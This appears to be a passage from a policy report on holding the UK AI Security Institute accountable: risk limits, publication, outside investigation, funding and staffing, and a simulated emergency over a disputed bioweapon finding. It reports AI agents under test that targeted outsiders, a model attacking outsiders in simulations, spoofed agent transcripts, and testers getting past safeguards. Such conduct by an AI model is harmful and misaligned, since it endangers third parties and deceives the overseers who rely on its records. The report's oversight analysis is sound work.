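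AISI will often hold evidence about one company's model that is relevant to another's. A court can let a company's outside lawyers see a rival's trade secrets on condition that they don't tell their client. For national security material, it can hold a closed hearing in which a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the company but generally can't discuss the secret evidence with it. Having a special advocate is a poor substitute for knowing the case against you, so AISI should rely on secret evidence only when it has no adequate alternative.

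Litigation also puts more pressure on a regulator to be lenient than to be strict. Marcus Bokkerink, then chair of the CMA, told the Lords inquiry that some of the world's best-resourced companies challenged its decisions in court, "and that is tough". A company that loses a month of sales has a strong reason to sue. But the people an unsafe model might harm next year don't yet know it, and a charity acting for them would struggle to afford the case.

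Under British consumer law, approved consumer groups can send the Competition and Markets Authority a "super-complaint" about a market that is harming consumers, and the authority must publish a reasoned reply within 90 days. An AI act could give approved charities and professional bodies the same right when they think the regulator has wrongly left a model on sale. The regulator could still refuse to act, but it would have to explain why, and a court could examine the explanation.

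### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

None of these mechanisms can settle how much danger the public should accept in return for AI's benefits. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", and that researchers should inform them. This is right in principle, because voters can remove a government whose choice they dislike. But the wording would allow a minister to set the limit by publishing a document. A vote in both Houses would be better. A government with a majority would usually win in the Commons, but it would have to defend the limit in public.

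Politicians dislike naming a tolerable number of deaths, and in Britain they have sometimes left it to officials. In 2001 the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed a limit without a vote in parliament. It would treat an industrial hazard as intolerable if the chance of a single accident killing 50 or more people exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year.

If parliament adopted a similar limit for AI, no company could release a model that pushed the yearly chance of a biological attack killing 50 or more people in Britain above 1 in 5,000. AISI can measure how much further untrained people get in laboratory exercises when they use a model, but it can't measure the chance of such an attack. To turn its results into a yearly risk, somebody has to assume how many people will attempt an attack and how often they would succeed unaided.

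Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 people try each year and each has a 1 in 200,000 chance of success. The risk is then 1 in 10,000. A model that triples their chances raises it to 3 in 10,000, which is over the limit of 2 in 10,000. If only 10 people try, the same model brings the risk to 1.5 in 10,000, which is under the limit. AISI's test result is the same in both cases, so whether the model goes on sale depends on the assumed number of attackers.

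Parliament can restrict this discretion but not remove it. AISI should publish its method, and as many of its assumptions as security allows, before it applies them to any model. Intelligence officials should estimate the number of attackers, because they know most about them. The government should say in advance what happens when the range of estimates includes values both above and below the limit, because choosing between caution and access is a political decision.

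The House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee wanted regulators' boards to be able to ask ministers for guidance when a decision involves a political trade-off. It complained that existing guidance was often a long list of the government's interests that "effectively ducks decisions". When a new trade-off arises, AISI's board could write to ministers for guidance, who would have 20 working days to publish an answer. The answer would have to apply to every company's models, so that a minister could not use it to make an exception for one launch.

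Parliament would do better to set the limit as a level of risk than as a test score, with AISI publishing the scores it treats as a warning and its reasons. A test score would be easier for companies to check themselves, but whoever designed the test would then largely decide what the limit meant, and a better model or leaked questions could make the score useless within months.

### What to publish and who checks the rest

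The public can judge AISI only by what it publishes. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked in October whether the institute was still fit for purpose. Outsiders can't fully answer that question while some of AISI's test results remain secret.

AISI can publish much about its tests without helping an attacker, including which model it tested, how long it had, what access the company gave it, whether the model crossed a warning level and whether the company fixed the fault. It should withhold working instructions for a weapon, perhaps permanently, but it can describe a method of getting round a model's safeguards once the company has repaired the weakness. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days before they publish a flaw, and AISI could start with the same period.

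Companies also want some information kept secret. Byrne told the prime minister in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions protect trade secrets and others spare embarrassment, but readers can't tell which. AISI should mark each redaction in its own reports with the reason, security or commercial secrecy, and the name of whoever requested it.

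Someone outside government must then check that the reasons are honest. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose nine members come from both Houses, already reads secret material. The prime minister could agree to add AISI's work to its remit without a new act. But the prime minister can delay the committee's reports, as Boris Johnson did. In 2025 the committee also complained that it relied on the Cabinet Office for staff and resources, even though it oversees part of that department.

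A better arrangement would be a panel of five MPs and peers, some from that committee and some from the committee that leads on AISI, with two technical advisers and staff employed by parliament. Every three months the panel would read a random sample of the passages AISI had withheld and publish how many it thought should have been public. Its members could not reveal what they had read, and over time they might come to share the testers' preference for secrecy, but the public could at least see from the count whether they ever disagreed with AISI's decisions.

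### Who investigates the tester

This question arose in practice last summer, when agents being tested by the AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted outsiders. AISI investigated itself and published the results, including some unflattering findings. One was that it had been too slow to reconsider an old judgement about the risks of internet access as models improved.

The same report called AISI "a capable organisation with strong safety practices". That may be true, but somebody else should make that judgement. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* differed in emphasis. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said of this and similar incidents at AI companies, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called AISI's experiment reasonable practice and supported the disclosure, but agreed that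 purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

AISI said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out the review's scope. When Narayan reported the incident to parliament in September, he described AISI's own investigation and did not mention an outside one.

METR has relevant experience. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, it spent six unpaid days on site at OpenAI and published its findings in August. It reported that 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so anyone investigating AISI would need the underlying computer records as well as the agents' accounts of what they did. But METR works in the same small field as AISI and has no power to demand records from it. AISI would therefore help to decide what METR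 could look at, and an organisation under investigation should not have that role.

The National Cyber Security Centre has the skills, but it advised AISI on securing its tests after the incident, so it would partly be checking its own advice. A minister could set up a statutory inquiry with power to compel witnesses, but the minister would write its terms of reference, and such inquiries often take years.

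The system for investigating the police is a better model. When someone dies or is seriously injured after contact with officers in England and Wales, the force must refer the case to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which decides whether to investigate and how. AISI has too few incidents to justify a permanent office. Parliament's lead committee could instead keep a list of three or four qualified investigators with no recent ties to AISI. AISI would refer any serious incident to them within 24 hours and preserve its records. The investigator would decide the scope, use legal powers to obtain documents and question staff, and publish a report within 90 days. AISI would still contain the damage and begin its own inquiry immediately, since nobody else could act as quickly.

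### A minimum reporting timetable

AISI published its full account 25 days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, so a 30-day limit for test results is realistic. The other dates leave the lead committee with two planned hearings a year, which it can probably manage.

| When | What happens | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident of its own | AISI refers the incident and preserves its records | Outside investigator, who reports within 90 days |
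| Within 30 days of a frontier model's launch | AISI publishes a summary of its tests, the access it had and any gaps in the text | The company, researchers and the press |
| Every three months | AISI lists the tests it has finished and hands over a sample of withheld passages | Panel of MPs and peers |
| Every six months | AISI's director gives evidence in public | Lead select committee |
| Every year | AISI publishes its accounts and annual report | National Audit Office and Public Accounts Committee |
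| Every year | The government confirms or changes the limit on acceptable risk | Both Houses, by a vote |
| Every two years | Outside scientists publish a review of AISI's methods | Lead select committee |
| Within three years of independence, then every five | The National Audit Office studies value for money | Public Accounts Committee |

The government should reply to each committee report within two months, as is already the convention. Rijo noted that the human rights committee's 20 recommendations on AI came with the same deadline. The convention has no legal force, so an act could require the responsible minister to appear before the committee within two weeks of a missed deadline. AISI's director would have to do the same if AISI missed one of its own deadlines.

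## Checking whether the body works

AISI could meet all those deadlines without changing what companies release. Assessing its effect requires looking at what the government spends, what AISI produces and what other people do differently as a result, which is the hardest to measure. Most of the figures come from AISI or its parent department, and both want it to look successful.

### Money and people

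The AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its budget at £66 million a year. In its last annual report, published in July, DSIT (2026) listed £240 million for AISI in a four-year settlement starting in 2026–27, or £60 million a year. The same settlement gives the research agency ARIA five times as much.

The chancellor announced another £120 million for AISI on 24 October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing, research and technical standards. It would raise AISI's budget by about half, to £90 million a year, if it were spread over the same four years. If it were spent in two years, the budget would double for that time, and then the extra money would run out. The Prime Minister's Office has since referred to "another £500 million" from the Budget, but that total also covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals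 and councils.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. DSIT counted more than 100 in July 2026, and Narayan still put the number at "over a hundred" in October. Such a round figure can't show whether AISI has 101 technical staff or 160, or whether 20 left over the summer.

Hiring probably limits the AI Security Institute (AISI) more than money does. Its *Cyber Security Researcher* advertisement offers £85,000 to £135,000, depending on seniority. Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers in London in 2025 typically offered more than £200,000, before shares. A hundred people at the top of AISI's range would cost £13.5 million a year before pensions and taxes, about a fifth of its budget. Roughly half of each package is a special allowance on top of an ordinary civil service salary, so if a government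 withdrew it, researchers' pay would fall by about half.

AISI also has to hire quickly. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that the people AISI wants often expect to go from application to first day in a week. The commission, which oversees fair hiring in the civil service, let AISI recruit a small number of specialists without open competition, provided it interviewed them thoroughly and reported back. It later raised the limit and offered the same arrangement to other organisations. This is useful outside evidence, but the commission was praising its own scheme and gave no figures for how fast AISI now hires.

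AISI doesn't appear to publish a turnover rate, and a single rate would be hard to interpret because it would combine resignations with expired appointments. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's head of testing on a 24-month temporary appointment. If 40 of 100 technical staff had similar terms, about 20 appointments would expire each year even if nobody resigned. AISI should therefore report the two separately, and say how many departing staff joined a company whose models it tests.

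Turnover among directors is easier to see. AISI has had at least three directors in three years. Dunton (2026) reported in *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG* that Ollie Ilott left for AISI's parent department, where he became interim director general for AI in August 2025. Adam Beaumont had been director for only a few months when he reviewed AISI's year in December 2025, and Henry de Zoete had succeeded him by November 2026.

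### What AISI has produced

AISI's most quoted result is the number of models it has tested. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) put the number at more than 30. DSIT gave the same figure almost seven months later, although AISI had by then published tests of newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Beaumont also reported that work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological safeguards had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", and that a project with the testing company Gray Swan had identified 62,000. The two figures are not directly comparable. The Gray Swan project counted every time a contestant made an AI agent break its rules, so many of the 62,000 may be variations on the same trick. The dozens of ways round the safeguards against biological weapons probably matter more.

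The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* credits AISI with helping companies to fix faults before their systems come into wide use. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that British and American government testers had found a way round its safeguards, and that it had restructured them as a result. OpenAI wrote the same month that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on its biological safeguards, some of which led to fixes. Both companies benefit from seeming cooperative, but neither had to admit that government testers had found its mistakes.

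Safeguards have also improved more generally. Computer Weekly reported in December 2025 that AISI could still get round the protections of every system it tested, but that doing so now took hours instead of minutes on some of them. Companies had their own reasons to improve their safeguards, so AISI can claim only part of the credit.

The best outside evidence concerns AISI's tools. AISI gives away Inspect, its testing software, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. This shows that other testers find Inspect useful, but not that it helps them catch more dangers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also call AISI "highly effective", but they cite DSIT's annual report for the weaknesses AISI has found, so their verdict is not fully independent of the government's.

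The influence of advice is the hardest result to trace. Andy Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI on the day he had AISI's letter published, but the letter did not cause everything he announced that day. Narayan had said seven weeks earlier that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency. AISI may have influenced that decision too, but outsiders would need to know what ministers had planned before they heard from AISI to tell whether it did.

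| Measure | Latest public figure or example | Where it comes from | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £60 million to £66 million a year | AISI and its former parent department | Yes, in part, from department accounts |
| New money | £120 million | The Treasury | Yes, once accounts show the spending |
| Technical staff | More than 100 | AISI, its former parent department and the AI minister | Not precisely |
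| Advertised pay | £85,000 to £135,000 | AISI | Yes |
| Models tested | More than 30 | AISI and its former parent department | Only those AISI or a company names |
| Weaknesses found | "Dozens" in work with two companies | AISI | Rarely |
| Fixes by companies | Repairs to biological safeguards | Outside: OpenAI and Anthropic | Partly, by repeating a test |
| Tools adopted | Inspect, used by several national institutes | AISI, and outside: Cavanaugh and Camilleri | Yes |
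| Advice acted on | A cabinet committee, announced with AISI's letter | The Prime Minister's Office | The timing, but not the cause |

### Why a count of tests says little

In the first three weeks of September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched five models: Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna. AISI tested Astra before its launch, but not Mythos 5.1. If the companies followed the White House's request to withhold the other three, AISI tested only one of the five. The total number of models it had tested still rose by one, even though this was probably its worst month for access.

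A three-day test through an ordinary account also adds as much to the total as a six-week trial with the filters off. AISI has found that letting an AI agent use more computing power changes how capable it appears, so even two tests of the same model may not be comparable. If ministers judged an institute by its total, it would have a reason to run many quick tests of minor variants.

The share of frontier models AISI tested before launch, how many days it tested them for and what access it had would be more useful than a running total. AISI could publish this information every three months without revealing any results. A high share wouldn't show that the tests were good, but a falling share would reveal a problem that the running total doesn't show.

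The government's own measures of success were little help in judging whether AISI worked. DSIT tracked progress on "technology you can trust", the objective that covered AISI's work, with a single indicator, the share of adults who say they have recently come across potentially harmful content online. That share was 66 per cent in the summer of 2025, and nothing AISI does is likely to change it much. DSIT's list of the ten main risks to its plans did not include losing access to AI models. Seven weeks after DSIT published the list, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it.

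### How to show that a launch changed

A convincing case that AISI changed or delayed a release would need five pieces of evidence:

- a dated finding that AISI sent to the company before launch
- the company's launch plan on that date
- a later change to the plan, such as a new date, a stronger filter or a capability left out
- a repeat test showing that the change worked
- the company's own earlier test results, showing that it had not already found the fault

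Beaumont's review doesn't name any release that AISI delayed. There may have been some, because companies rarely announce such delays. A fault that engineers repair in two days may also not move the launch date. But in the best-documented public case, AISI found Astra attacking outsiders in simulations, and OpenAI still launched it on schedule.

AISI could publish a yearly tally without revealing secrets. Suppose it reported 20 serious faults to companies before launch, and they fixed 12 before launch, 5 afterwards and 3 not at all. If the companies had already found 7 of the 12 themselves, AISI could fairly take credit for the other five. Parliament would learn much more from that figure than from a claim of "dozens". Companies would be tempted to say they had already known about a fault, so they should hand over their own results before they see AISI's.

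Even a good tally would miss some of AISI's influence, because a company may test its model more carefully when it knows AISI will test it too. Companies are the best source of evidence on this effect. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee next questions them, it could ask each company to name one launch it changed because of AISI and to supply the dated records, in private if necessary.

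### A disputed finding on a Friday afternoon

Annual figures are a poor measure of how AISI would cope in an emergency. Beaumont reported that AISI had run several exercises with national security officials and other parts of government. A similar exercise could test what happens when a company rejects a finding.

At 3 pm on a Friday, AISI finds that an American company's new model gives serious help with a biological weapon. In 6 of 20 attempts, a tester got past the filters and the model correctly solved a problem that normally stops people without specialist training. The company plans to launch the model at 6 pm on Monday. It replies that AISI tested last week's filters, and that company staff succeeded in only 1 of 20 attempts against the new ones.

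AISI's most thorough trials would take weeks, but over the weekend it can repeat its attempts against the new filters. If 9 of 60 attempts succeed, the new filters have halved the success rate from 30 per cent to 15 per cent, which is still three times what the company found. AISI and the company may then agree on the facts but disagree about whether 15 per cent is too high.

The table shows who could act under each arrangement. Neither parliamentary committee has drafted emergency procedures, so the table assumes that both new bodies would have the 14-day hold proposed earlier, a published government limit on risk, and staff on call at weekends.

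| Time | Today | AISI plus a separate regulator | Single statutory body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 3 pm | AISI tells the company, the prime minister's office and its American counterpart | AISI also sends its raw results to the regulator's duty officer | The testers tell the company, the enforcement team and the board |
| Friday, 6 pm | The company disputes the finding, and AISI can only ask it to wait | The regulator can demand the company's test results | The body can demand the company's test results |
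| Saturday, 10 am | The prime minister can telephone the company's chief executive | The regulator's specialists question AISI and the company | A second team of testers checks the first team's work |
| Sunday, 2 pm | AISI reports the 9 successes in 60, and the company decides whether to launch | The regulator compares the result with the government's limit, and can impose a hold | The body makes the same comparison, and can impose a hold |
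| Monday, 10 am | Ministers can warn the public or ask Washington to act | The company can ask a judge to lift the hold early | The company can ask a judge to lift the hold early |
| Monday, 6 pm | The model launches, unless the company has agreed to wait or Washington has stopped it | The company may not offer the model in Britain | The company may not offer the model in Britain |
| By Wednesday evening | AISI can go on testing a model that is already in use | A judge reviews the hold | A judge reviews the hold |

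**Today's arrangements could first fail at 6 pm on Friday, when the company says no.** Until then they work rather well. Jade Leung could use her two posts to get the finding to the prime minister's advisers within minutes, and Burnham could speak to the company's chief executive at the weekend, as he did with Anthropic's in November. A chief executive might well agree to wait if the prime minister asked, but might refuse if they believed AISI was wrong and expected a rival to launch on Tuesday.

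Ministers would then have few options. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make temporary emergency regulations if a disaster is happening or about to happen. They did not use that power even during the Covid-19 pandemic. To use it here, government lawyers would have to argue on a Sunday that a product launch counted as an emergency. The US government could probably act more effectively, as its June directive to Anthropic showed, but its officials might trust the company's tests more than AISI's.

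**With a separate regulator, the weak point is earlier, at the Friday afternoon handover.** The duty officer may not understand the finding, or the law may not clearly allow AISI to pass on the company's confidential material. Either problem could take up most of Saturday. The regulator also needs its own specialists, because it will have to explain to a judge why it believed AISI's figure of 9 in 60 over the company's figure of 1 in 20. If only two people at the regulator can do that and both are on holiday, it may hesitate to impose a hold it can't defend.

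**A single body could fail on the same afternoon, before anyone outside it knows about the finding.** If it had approved the model on Wednesday, the director who signed the approval would have a reason on Friday to ask for one more test before telling the board. The testers in the table therefore go straight to the board. A single body would be in a much stronger position if it had not yet approved the model, because it could refuse approval and the company would have to prove its case.

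With either new body in place, the company might delay the launch everywhere while it fixed the fault. But it could still launch abroad, so AISI should send its evidence to Washington on Friday afternoon, whatever powers it has at home.

The exercise should allow for the company being right. If the company postponed its launch worldwide and a judge lifted the hold on Wednesday evening, it would have lost two days of extra sales, or about $33 million if it expected the model to bring in $500 million a month. Organisers should count an unjustified hold as a failure too, though a much smaller one than letting people use the model to build a weapon.

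To make the exercise realistic, they should call the real duty numbers without warning and make one important person unreachable. They should mainly record how many hours pass between AISI's finding and a decision by someone other than the company, though under today's arrangements there might never be such a decision.

### Warning signs

AISI's list of updates can be used to check for delayed publication. AISI published its tests of OpenAI's o1 13 days after the launch, its tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 28 days and some results on Claude Opus 4.5 after two days. Its account of Astra took 25 days. These four cases show no obvious trend. A single report that takes two months may only mean that a company needed time to fix a fault, but it would be worrying if alarming results regularly took longer to appear than reassuring ones.

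AISI has so far been quick to disclose its own mistakes. It disclosed last summer's incident within nine days of discovering it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). It would be a bad sign if the public first heard of the next incident from a journalist or a victim.

Unexplained loss of access to companies' models is a warning sign. When a company launches a frontier model, readers can check whether its system card mentions AISI. A missing test may be harmless if the model is a minor update. Two launches in a row without a test, with no explanation from the company or AISI, would be much harder to excuse. It also matters who tells the public first. The public learned about the White House's request in September from Politico, not from AISI or ministers.

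**Vacant senior posts.** AISI's website names two research directors but no chief scientist or chief technology officer, the posts Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung used to hold. AISI may have shared out their work sensibly, and it has advertised for other senior leaders, including in the Civil Service's *Chief Research Officer* notice. A gap of a few months is normal in a field where recruitment is hard. It would be more serious if AISI went six months without a permanent member of staff responsible for signing off test results, or if several leaders left within weeks of a dispute with ministers.

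The best way to check whether findings lead to action is to follow one finding through several models. OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra since AISI reported the simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra. If AISI repeats that test on each new version and the rate stays near 12 per cent, OpenAI is not fixing the problem, even if both praise their partnership. Readers should ask for an explanation if AISI stops reporting the rate.

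Readers can track AISI's advice to ministers in the same way. The Straits Times reported that AISI's November letter warned there was "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. If AISI repeats that warning in November 2027 and still has no legal right to see a new model, ministers will have gone a year without acting on its advice.
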